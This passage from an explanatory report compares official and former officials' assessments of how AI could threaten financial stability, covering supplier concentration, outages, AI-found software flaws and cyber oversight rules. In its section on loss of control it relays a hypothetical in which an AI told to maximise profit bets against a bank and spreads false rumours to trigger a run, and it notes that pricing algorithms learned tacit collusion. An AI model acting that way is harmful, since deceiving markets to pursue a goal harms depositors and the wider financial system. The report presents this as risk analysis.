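Three years later, Gensler and Lily Bailey, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a bolder argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They called deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations, a "fundamental discontinuity" from earlier methods. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, reports that they described five ways it could lead to a crisis. The FSB later cited them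 when it noted that models trained on similar data tend to make similar predictions, and that similar trading models can worsen price swings, make it harder to find buyers, and raise the chance of a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes.

Gensler still held this view as SEC chair. In 2023 he warned that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses, could become a "concentrated risk", according to OODA Loop's *Is Deep Learning the Future of Financial Stability or Volatility and Crisis* (2023). He thought "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" might start in predictive software.

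A bust in AI investment would support his 2026 forecast but not these earlier warnings about shared models, because investors could lose their money even if every bank's models worked perfectly.

### The longer list of 2024

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew much wider attention to large language models, which are foundation models that work with text. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on published research, FSB members' experience and meetings with industry. The FSB singled out four vulnerabilities: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour, cyberattacks, and errors that firms fail to catch in their own models.

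The FSB could now be more specific about suppliers than in 2017. Banks that use language models generally rely on outside suppliers for chips, cloud computing and the model itself. The FSB found that chips were the most concentrated of these markets and model training the most competitive. A bank that switches to a different AI developer may therefore still depend on the same chipmaker and cloud company.

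The FSB also said firms might end up using the same models because they imitate each other, a popular model may improve as more people use it, and there may be few good alternatives. Developers often do not disclose their training data, so two firms could depend on the same data without knowing it. The FSB expected little effect on markets if firms used language models mainly to draft documents and find information, but said the effect could be large if they used them to devise investment strategies and manage risk.

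The FSB now listed cyberattack, a minor theme in 2017, among the four main vulnerabilities. AI could help less skilled attackers write malicious software and impersonate people, and the FSB cited research in which language models hacked websites without human help. It also cited a survey of central banks' cybersecurity experts, most of whom expected generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to bring more benefits than risks for security. The FSB still thought attackers might gain more in the near term, because banks were adopting the technology cautiously and criminals had no reason to be cautious. This is a good argument about the near term, but it does not show who would have the advantage once banks caught up.

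The last of the four risks comes more from mistakes than from malice. A language model can give a false answer that sounds confident, and its output is usually free text, which is harder to score for accuracy than a numerical forecast. The FSB worried that AI tools were so easy to use that firms would adopt them before learning to check them.

It then discussed several other dangers in less detail, including AI systems that do not work as intended or within the law, and disinformation. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, seems to have briefly moved American share prices.

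The FSB's recommendations were mild compared with the dangers it listed. It wrote that authorities "may wish to" fill gaps in their data, check whether existing rules were adequate, and improve their expertise. It thought existing rules already addressed many of the vulnerabilities, because a bank remains responsible for its suppliers and models whether or not they involve AI.

### Three expert assessments

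Over the next 13 months, three other groups covered many of the same topics. In December 2024 a panel of economists, computer scientists and policy specialists delivered a report on AI to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, who had commissioned it. Luis Videgaray, a former finance minister of Mexico, chaired the panel, two years before Paulson wrote his article.

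In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024) had a wider remit than the FSB. A newsletter summary with the same title mentions growth, productivity and inequality as well as financial stability and cybersecurity. The G7 High-Level Panel of Experts intended its report as a reference for policymakers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial and Economic Policy Making* (2025), it acknowledged that the full effects of AI were unclear and that its members had differed in their views and emphasis. Paulson did not need colleagues to agree with him, which may be one reason his proposals are more definite.

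The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published an assessment in April 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), it concentrated on banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and the changing threat from cyberattacks. The committee recognised that AI could strengthen both attackers and defenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) also reports that the committee expected AI to save workers time, improve firms' decisions and speed up scientific discovery.

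MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025) reports that the committee planned to expand its monitoring. *Bank of England considers financial stability implications of AI*, from the law firm Linklaters, adds that the Bank accepted that more regulation might be needed. The committee's caution matters more in practice than the same words from the FSB or the G7 panel because the committee has binding powers.

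The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers took a more theoretical approach. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) asked how AI might create such risk. In a shorter policy note (2025), they began with five familiar sources of systemic risk: promises of ready cash backed by assets that are hard to sell, shared exposures, close connections between firms, services with no substitute, and leverage.

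They then identified five features of AI that could make these worse: a market with few suppliers and high barriers to entry, similar models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust in AI, and speed. Similar models, for example, could lead many lenders into the same bad loans, and speed could leave a bank less time to raise cash during a run. The method makes it easier to see which part of a danger comes from AI and which part already existed, but it does not show how large any of the dangers is.

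The risk of excessive trust depends on people as much as on technology. A bank may require an employee to approve every decision an AI system makes, but if the system is right 99 times out of 100, the employee may stop checking. The employee would still approve each decision but would catch very few errors.

Cecchetti and colleagues proposed a mix of competition policy, consumer protection, and changes to financial regulation and supervision. The ESRB described the approach as "thoughtful and measured" in its press release, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). A year later, Paulson called for an urgent national effort.

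### What the authorities could not measure

All of these assessments rest on very little data. The FSB wrote in 2017 that data on the use of AI in finance were "largely unavailable". By 2024 some national authorities had collected figures, but the FSB described them as irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions. The authorities knew even less about lightly regulated firms, which include many of the nonbanks that worry Carstens and Knot.

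In October 2025 the FSB published another report on how authorities could monitor AI. The FSB surveyed and interviewed its members and again drew attention to the small number of suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). It was still working out how to collect information it had lacked when it published its first report eight years earlier.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, found in 2024 that three quarters of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to start within three years, according to Treasury Today (2025). But the share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of systemic risk. In one country, 75 of 100 banks might use several different models to summarise documents, while in another, 75 of 100 might all use the same model to approve loans. The share is the same in both countries,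 but a fault in a model could do far more damage in the second.

To tell these cases apart, a supervisor would need to know what each system does, whether a person can overrule it, who supplies it, and how long it would take to replace. The FSB could not even establish whether AI played a central or a supporting role in the lending, insurance and investment firms that used it. Banks may lack some of this information too. For example, a bank that buys fraud-detection software may not know that its supplier rents computers from the same cloud company that hosts the bank's backup system.

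Many regulators also lack the skills to use better data. The FSB cited a survey of 64 financial regulators in which most reported shortages of expertise in data science and information technology.

The shortage of data weakens both reassuring and alarming claims. The earlier reports cannot show that the risk is small. The former officials who wrote in 2026 had no better figures on how banks use AI, and relied on public information such as investment totals, suppliers' market shares and news of outages. Paulson's proposed duty to report dangerous behaviour by models would help the government learn how often AI systems go wrong, but not how many banks would be in trouble if a particular system did.

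### A comparison with the nonbank warning

Former officials have much better evidence when they write about an older risk. Carstens and Knot led the Group of Thirty's study of nonbanks, published in April 2026. The members of its working group were mostly former central bankers, but they also included Andrew Bailey, the serving governor of the Bank of England. The Group of Thirty's announcement of the study does not mention AI.

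The Group of Thirty pointed to three occasions when trouble among nonbanks had spread: the 2008 crisis, the market turmoil of March 2020, and the sharp fall in British government bonds in autumn 2022. Each time, central banks had to intervene on a large scale. The group also noted that nonbanks now account for more than half of all financial intermediation, which channels money from savers to borrowers.

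The group recommended a minimum "haircut", the gap between an asset's value and the amount a lender will advance against it. With a 5% haircut, a fund that buys $100 of bonds must put in at least $5 of its own money, which limits its leverage on those bonds to 20 to 1. The group also recommended stress tests that cover the links between banks and nonbanks, and new ways for central banks to lend to selected nonbanks in an emergency.

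The study's language was at least as strong as that of the AI warnings. Carstens said that delay could expose the world to "a crisis of unprecedented scale", and *Nonbank Loans Threaten New Global Financial Crisis* (Quinn) reports a comparison with 2008. *For warning signs of the next global financial crisis* (Tran, 2026) calls the study's title "rather alarmist" and argues that supervisors should watch banks as well as nonbanks. Tran and the group were disagreeing about how to interpret a record of past crises. No comparable record exists for AI, so readers have to judge the AI warnings mainly by the quality of their reasoning.

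In October 2024, the IMF (2024) wrote that AI might help nonbanks grow further. That could shift more trading and lending to the firms the authorities know least about, even if every AI system worked as intended.

### The reports and warnings side by side

The table compares the six assessments of AI with former officials' main warnings from 2026. Most of the official reports list dangers without estimating which is most likely, so the third column gives the danger each report lists first or emphasises most.

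| Source | Mechanisms | Listed first or emphasised | Evidence | Time horizon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, 2017 | Suppliers, shared data and algorithms, opaque models | Suppliers | Workshops, existing research | Coming years | Monitoring, testing, audits |
| Gensler and Bailey, 2020 | Similar predictions, flash crashes | Similar predictions | Properties of deep learning | As use spreads | Closer oversight |
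| Financial Stability Board, 2024 | Suppliers, correlated behaviour, cyberattack, model errors | Suppliers | Research, members' experience, industry meetings | Cyberattack soon, job losses later | Better data, review of rules, more expertise |
| Videgaray and colleagues, 2024 | Financial instability, cyberattack, inequality | Members differed | Expert judgement | Unclear | A reference for policymakers |
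| Bank of England, 2025 | Banks' decisions, trading, suppliers, cyberattack | Banks' and insurers' decisions | Firms' current uses of AI | Highly uncertain | Monitoring, perhaps more regulation |
| Cecchetti and colleagues, 2025 | Few suppliers, similar models, poor monitoring, excessive trust, speed | Few suppliers | Theory of systemic risk | As use spreads | Competition policy, consumer protection, adjusted financial rules |
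| Paulson, 2026 | Outages, cyberattack, dangerous models, hidden debt | Outages and cyberattack | Recent outages, Silicon Valley Bank | Now | Incident reports, certification of models, shared defences, limits on risky financing |
| Gensler, 2026 | Overinvestment, hidden debt | Overinvestment | Past booms, spending figures | Before November 2028 | Preparation by households |
| Orynbayev, 2026 | AI incidents that frighten investors | Loss of trust | Hacks, a company's share filing | The next major incident | A Department of AI |
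| Mendonca and Baily, 2026 | Job losses, suppliers | Job losses | Company examples, forecasts, market shares | 2030 to 2060 for jobs | Retraining, limits on dependence, stress tests |

The 2017 report treated AI as a tool inside banks, while the former officials considered AI in the wider world. But by 2024 the FSB was also writing about criminals, disinformation and mass job losses, so official bodies and former officials differ less than it may appear from the table.

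The FSB had already connected AI's effects on jobs to unpaid debts, a link that Mendonca and Baily leave out, but it placed this among the longer-term effects, whose size and timing it considered uncertain.

### Attackers and weak targets

Paulson's warning about cyberattacks mostly extends earlier ones. The FSB had already argued that AI would help attackers and that an attack on a critical supplier could threaten financial stability. Paulson gives more attention to hospitals, telecoms networks and utilities, which financial regulators do not supervise.

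The evidence has also changed. In 2024 the FSB had to rely on research showing that a language model could hack a website. By 2026 Orynbayev could cite an attack by OpenAI's agents on a real company. The attack did not damage the financial system, but it makes the first step in the argument much harder to dismiss.

### The AI industry as a borrower

The concern about AI companies' debts departs further from the earlier reports. In 2017 the FSB listed investment in AI as a benefit, because it would add directly to economic growth. In 2024 it quoted an IMF forecast that the financial sector's own spending on AI would rise from $166 billion in 2023 to $400 billion by 2027, and treated this as a sign of adoption. It did not consider what would happen to lenders if the investment did not pay off.

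The FSB wrote in 2024 that large technology companies had invested heavily in the leading AI developers and formed strong links with them. It discussed these ties as a possible cause of concentration, since a developer with a rich backer can obtain chips that its rivals cannot. Former officials now see similar ties as a way for losses to spread.

Eastmoney's *美前财长警示AI热潮* (2026) reports that Robert Rubin, US Treasury secretary during the internet boom of the late 1990s, warned in October about "circular risk", meaning overlapping commitments among suppliers, customers and investors. Suppose a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Investors who valued the chipmaker expecting those sales to continue would lose money too.

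In its 2017 report, the FSB warned that the insolvency of a large AI supplier could have systemic effects. It was concerned about the banks that depended on the supplier's services, whereas Gensler and Paulson are concerned about the supplier's lenders. If a cloud company went bankrupt and shut down, its lenders would lose money at the same time as its banking customers lost a service. Some banks might be both lenders and customers, but neither the earlier reports nor the 2026 warnings estimate how many.

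The FSB's omission is understandable because both of its reports were about the use of AI in financial services, and much of the borrowing came later. Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, shared the former officials' new concern. CNN (2026) reported that he warned about the high valuations of AI companies and rising debt in his letter to the G20 in August 2026.

### Loss of control and the release of models

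Official reports gradually paid more attention to whether humans can control AI. In 2017 the FSB mentioned "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, only in an annex on ethics. In 2024 it gave an example from Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US national bank regulator. An AI system instructed to maximise profit could bet that a bank's share price would fall and then spread false rumours to start a run on the bank.

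This example is more precise than Paulson's reference to systems slipping outside their controls. The AI system in it needs only a goal and too few limits on how to pursue it, not a wish to harm anyone. But the example was hypothetical, and the nearest experimental evidence the FSB cited was research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other. Those experiments show that software can discover a harmful strategy nobody programmed, but not that an AI system would attack a bank, which would require it to plan over a longer period and deceive people.

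Paulson departs further from the earlier reports in his remedy. The FSB and the ESRB's advisers wanted better information, more competition and better supervision of financial firms, while Paulson wants a certification system that could prevent a developer from releasing a model. The difference is probably as much about authority as opinion, because a bank regulator can tell a bank not to use a model but usually has no power over the company that made it.

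But Andrew Bailey, a serving official, had raised the question of release before Paulson did. In the same August letter, he urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. On this point, whether a warning dates from 2024 or 2026 seems to matter more than whether it came from a serving or former official.

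The FSB's 2024 analysis also suggests a drawback of certification that Paulson does not discuss. The FSB noted that models anyone can download reduce dependence on a few suppliers but could increase some cyber risks. A strict certification system might keep such models away from American banks and so make the banks depend even more on a handful of large developers, which is what Mendonca and Baily want to prevent.

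Correlated behaviour was central to Gensler's 2020 paper and one of the FSB's four main vulnerabilities in 2024, but it is not a main concern in any of the four 2026 warnings in the table. The problem has not been solved, and it is harder to see than a hack or a large debt because a shared error may leave no trace until many firms act on it at once.

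## Could one outage or cyberattack disable many institutions at once?

The FSB put dependence on a few suppliers first in both of its reports on AI, and several outages since then have supported its warning. A single technical failure can already interrupt service at many banks for hours. To endanger the financial system, a failure would probably have to last much longer, hit a service that nobody else can provide, or leave people unsure whether their account balances are right. Frontier AI makes such a failure more likely because it gives banks new shared suppliers and speeds up the discovery of flaws in software that almost everyone uses.

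### How separate banks come to share a weak point

Suppose a bank buys software that checks card payments for fraud. The software company sends each suspicious payment to a language model made by an AI developer, and the developer runs that model on computers it rents from a cloud company. The bank has a contract only with the software company, so a supervisor who reads the bank's contracts may learn nothing about the developer or the cloud company. If the cloud company's computers fail, the model stops working, and the bank must either let suspicious payments through unchecked or hold them all.

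Suppose 50 banks use models from three vendors, with 17 using vendor A, 17 using B and 16 using C. A fault at one vendor would affect only about a third of the banks. But if all three vendors rent from the same cloud company, one cloud failure can stop all 50.

Suppose each vendor has a fault of its own on one day in 1,000, and so does each cloud. If the vendors use three separate clouds whose faults are unrelated, all 50 banks lose their models on the same day about once in 340,000 years. If the vendors share a cloud, this happens about once every three years. But each bank's own service fails equally often in both cases, so no single bank has much reason to object to the shared cloud.

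The real difference is smaller, because cloud companies divide their data centres into regions to contain faults, so a whole cloud rarely fails at once, and because faults at different clouds are not entirely unrelated. But the effect still runs in the same direction, and a supervisor who counts only the vendors will miss it.

Backup plans have a similar problem. A bank may plan to switch to another vendor if its own fails, which works well when only one bank switches. But if vendor A fails, 17 banks send their work to B and C at the same time, and demand on those two rises by about half. Unless B and C keep that much computing power idle, which is expensive, they will have to slow down or turn customers away.

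The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the supply of cloud computing was more concentrated than the supply of AI models. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Outside suppliers had built a third of firms' AI applications, up from 17% in 2022.

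The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a more recent international survey, found that the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed. OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of firms, Google's at 57%, Anthropic's at 35% and those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 15%. The two surveys measure different things, so they don't show whether concentration is rising.

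The Cambridge percentages add up to far more than 100, so many firms use several developers, which should help when one of them fails. But the figures don't show which model a firm uses for its important work, because a firm that uses OpenAI for nearly everything and Google for one experiment counts once for each. Google also sells cloud computing, so a bank that chose Google's model as a backup might already depend on the company for cloud services.

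### From CrowdStrike to November 2026

The best-known recent failure of a shared supplier, which did not involve AI, happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but recovery took days because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

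On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Virginia interrupted websites and apps around the world. In Britain, Lloyds Bank and Halifax relied on these data centres, and their customers had trouble reaching their accounts. The outage caused a great deal of inconvenience, but the financial system kept working.

AI played a larger part in a series of American outages in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a Microsoft failure that interrupted email for millions of people, a nationwide halt to flights, trouble at JPMorgan Chase, and the loss of a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), all within a week.

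JPMorgan's technical failure, on Monday 16 November, is the most relevant to finance. Thousands of customers at several large banks reported problems (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). Payments through Zelle, a service that American banks own jointly, were also slow, although Zelle's network was working. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in equipment on its premises. Its spokesman said this was "not a systemic issue", because other banks had trouble only when dealing with JPMorgan.

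He was right about the cause, but other banks deal with JPMorgan all day, so an outage at the largest American bank can slow them down even if they share no software with it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, writes that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, whereas Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services were working on the Monday. Customers cannot easily tell an outage at their own bank from one at another bank, since a payment that does not arrive looks like a fault at their own.

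Nobody involved called this an attack. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain that it was not one. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed rushed patches (software updates that repair flaws), an explanation that soon spread. By their account, AI models had found so many flaws that organisations were installing more patches than their systems could handle.

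Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated this story misleading because it relied on anonymous sources and contradicted public statements by JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator. That rating was fair on 18 November, but Scott Bessent, the serving Treasury secretary, then said on television that a patch had caused the glitch at JPMorgan (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Two days later Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America, also blamed patching for the banks' glitches, as Betz reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026).

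A patch can introduce a bug, so Bessent's account is compatible with JPMorgan's first statement. Patching now looks like the probable cause of the banks' outages, though a bank may well prefer that explanation to admitting that its systems are old. The explanation is weaker for the week's outages as a whole, because administration officials say they were not connected.

The growth in patching makes the explanation easier to believe. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 2,000 chance of disrupting an important service, a bank that installed 170 in a month would have about an 8% chance of at least one disruption, and a bank that installed 1,400 would have about a 50% chance. This assumes that the bank tests each fix as carefully as before, but Cliff Steinhauer, a security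 specialist quoted by Forlini, says staff do not always have time to do so.

Bessent compared a patch to a vaccine that leaves the patient with a sore arm. The comparison is reasonable for the bank itself, but an outage caused by a patch can also slow other people's payments. His interviewer also said that the outages had led some customers to withdraw cash. She gave no figures, and no one has reported lasting damage from the withdrawals, but withdrawals like these could turn an outage into a run.

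### Mythos and the race to patch

Most software contains undiscovered flaws. Finding a serious one used to take a skilled specialist a long time, which limited both attackers and defenders, but frontier AI reduces the time and skill needed. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, its makers write a patch that every organisation using the software has to install. Publishing the patch also alerts attackers that unpatched systems are vulnerable, so a bank has to install it quickly. But if the bank skips testing the patch, it risks causing an outage of its own.

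This problem dominated the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank in April 2026. Officials had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but just over a week beforehand Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Financial Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Andrew Bailey, the serving governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Bessent had already gathered the heads of large Wall Street banks and Jay Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to discuss it.

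Officials in Washington worried most that Mythos could combine several flaws without human direction, on a scale beyond what people could manage. A bank's security has many layers, so a flaw in one is often harmless by itself. A model that can find a way through several layers makes this layered security less reliable.

Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan, so that they could repair their systems. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". His bank had used the model, so his remark is better evidence than the general alarm, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker could have used to reach customers' money.

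Most European regulators and banks had no such access. An executive at one large European bank told the Financial Times that it was "too early to know" how serious the threat was. Restricting a dangerous model to trusted companies is sensible, but it gives a head start to the companies the developer chooses.

The feared wave of attacks did not follow quickly. Nearly five months after the meetings, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Perhaps the patches arrived in time, attackers did not yet have comparable models, or turning a flaw into a profitable crime is harder than officials assumed. These explanations have very different implications for what happens next, and we cannot tell from the absence of attacks which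 is right.

### Payment systems

Banks were especially worried about payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that advanced models had increased banks' fear of an outage that would make it hard to send money. Warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment rails helped persuade Bessent to take up the subject.

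Payment systems matter because banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. Suppose a bank starts the day with 10, expects to receive 60 and must pay out 65. Normally it ends the day with 5. If a failure elsewhere holds back 20 of the incoming money, the bank has only 50 and is 15 short. It must borrow the difference or delay some of its payments. If it delays them, the banks waiting for that money run short too, even if every bank in the chain is solvent.

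A central bank can lend generously for a day or two while technicians restore the system. Corrupted records would be much harder to fix. Martin describes a worst case from Britain's *National Risk Register*, in which a sophisticated attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on its hard drives. Rebuilding the systems could take years, and many people might stop trusting their account balances and withdraw their money. Lending to the banks would not solve this, because nobody would be sure who owned what.

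The Risk Register describes this scenario so that the government can prepare for it, and its inclusion doesn't mean that it is likely. The FSB still wants institutions to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from scratch, as Bailey wrote in his August letter to the G20.

Christopher Waller, the serving Federal Reserve governor who oversees its payment services, thinks AI could make payments more efficient and more secure while also creating new risks, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments*. A payment system that improves on average might still fail more severely on its worst day.

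### The PHP emergency and the Binance theft

People often cite two incidents from October 2026 as signs of what is coming. The first involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that on 21 October PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes.

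Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This shows that attackers could exploit the flaws, and that a leak can force organisations to restrict their own services before anyone attacks them. But researchers on the defending side found the flaws first, and most websites seem to have come through unharmed, so the episode does not show that AI gives attackers the advantage.

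PHP also differs from the usual shared supplier because anyone may use it for free. A bank whose website runs on PHP has no contract with a PHP company and may not think of it as a supplier. A supervisor who lists every large technology contract in the country could therefore still miss software that thousands of firms depend on.

Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, during which the thieves took control of a Binance AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the takeover of the tool was the only new part of the theft and that the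 other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that frontier AI makes criminals more capable, and better evidence that companies create a new weakness when they give AI tools access to valuable systems. Banks that want AI agents to move money or change records could create the same weakness. But Binance is one company, so we can't infer much from its loss about whether an attacker could disable many banks at once.

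Less spectacular breaches may be more typical. In November JPMorgan, Mastercard and Visa each disclosed that attackers had broken into outside suppliers, according to ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026). JPMorgan and Mastercard said the attackers had obtained email addresses and similar data. All three said their own services were unaffected, and JPMorgan found no connection between the breach and its outage that week. The companies did not name the suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three companies had any of them in common.

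### Will defenders win in the end?

The main argument for optimism is that defenders can use the same models, and that when they fix a flaw in shared software, no attacker can use it any longer. Steinhauer, the security specialist, expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each month its programmers add 100 more, and its security staff find and repair a tenth of them, or 100, so the total stays at 1,000. Then a new AI model lets the staff find half of the remaining flaws every month.

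| Month | Flaws at the start | Repaired | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The company has a few hard months, and in the first it makes five times as many repairs as usual. But it ends up with a fifth as many flaws and makes no more repairs than before. On this view, the outages of November 2026 were a temporary side effect of making software much safer.

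The optimistic result depends on the company adding flaws no faster than before. If programmers use AI to write far more code and add 300 flaws a month, the company ends up repairing 300 a month and always has 600 left. Better models may also find kinds of flaw that earlier ones missed, which would start the cycle again. Some old systems are so fragile that their owners are afraid to change them, so an attacker could use a flaw there long after it became widely known.

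Some evidence supports the optimists. The PHP researchers used AI to find the flaws before criminals did, and by September nobody had seen the widespread exploitation that officials feared in April. Large banks are also spending heavily. Forlini cites a CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Mythos exposed. OpenAI gave vetted security organisations its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in the same week as the IMF meetings.

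Most of this evidence concerns institutions with money and early access. PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says AI Is Blessing and Threat to Bank Security* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current head of bank supervision, has described AI as both a danger and a benefit to banks. She is probably right, but the benefits may go mostly to large banks and the dangers to small ones. This is partly why Paulson wants the government to give smaller institutions shared security tools.

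### Do the rules on critical suppliers cover AI developers?

The European Union and Britain have both given financial regulators some authority over technology companies that banks cannot easily do without. The EU's authority comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that provides these firms with computing services, including software and data analysis, counts as a technology supplier. But EU authorities directly oversee only the suppliers they have designated as critical.

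The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, began selecting critical technology suppliers by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, each of which now has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities.

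Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list of 19 providers. The list also includes IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts the 19 into providers of cloud computing, data centres, networks and financial technology. None is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

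According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring the risk from outside suppliers since 2017, and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law needed for that oversight in 2023. Four cloud companies, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, were the first "critical third parties" to come under the new rules, on 13 July 2026.

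The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators can demand information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* adds that those rules cover how a supplier manages risks in its own supply chain, which could help regulators spot risks from the companies it depends on. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* says that oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, and that banks remain responsible for managing their own dependence on suppliers.

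Both regimes could therefore cover AI developers, but so far they do so mostly through cloud providers. A model that a bank uses through Google Cloud or Microsoft runs on a designated company's computers, and regulators can ask how that company would keep the service running. They have much less power over a specialist developer's own failures, such as a faulty model update. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury has designated the cloud companies, but the FCA's list names no specialist AI developer.

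There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate AI developers, because designation is meant for suppliers whose failure would threaten stability, and a bank that uses a chatbot to draft memos can manage without it for a week. This case weakens as banks use models to approve payments or detect fraud, and 76% of firms in the Cambridge survey already use OpenAI. Regulators also need time to learn how a developer works before they can usefully supervise it, which is a reason to start before the dependence becomes critical.

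Even complete coverage would leave several of the dangers in place. The rules can make a cloud company more reliable, but they don't require banks to use more than one, and they don't apply to free software such as PHP as they do to a contracted supplier. They would not have prevented a fault in JPMorgan's own equipment, although other rules require banks to look after their systems. Most importantly, they concern whether a supplier's service keeps working, so a regulator could use them to make Anthropic improve its backup systems, but not to decide who may use a model that finds flaws in other organizations' systems.

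The first designations came five years after the Financial Policy Committee's conclusion about cloud companies. Designating AI developers should not take as long, because the Treasury can now do so without a new act of Parliament.

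## Will AI make institutions err together, and faster than anyone can intervene?

Lenders that share an AI model may all misjudge a recession together, even if the model never breaks down, and each may take the others' lending as a sign that it is right. Experiments suggest that different language models share many of their mistakes, but give weaker support to the fear that AI agents will copy each other more than people do. The danger from speed is easier to establish, because depositors brought down a large American bank in two days in 2023 without AI.

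### How much does sharing a model matter?

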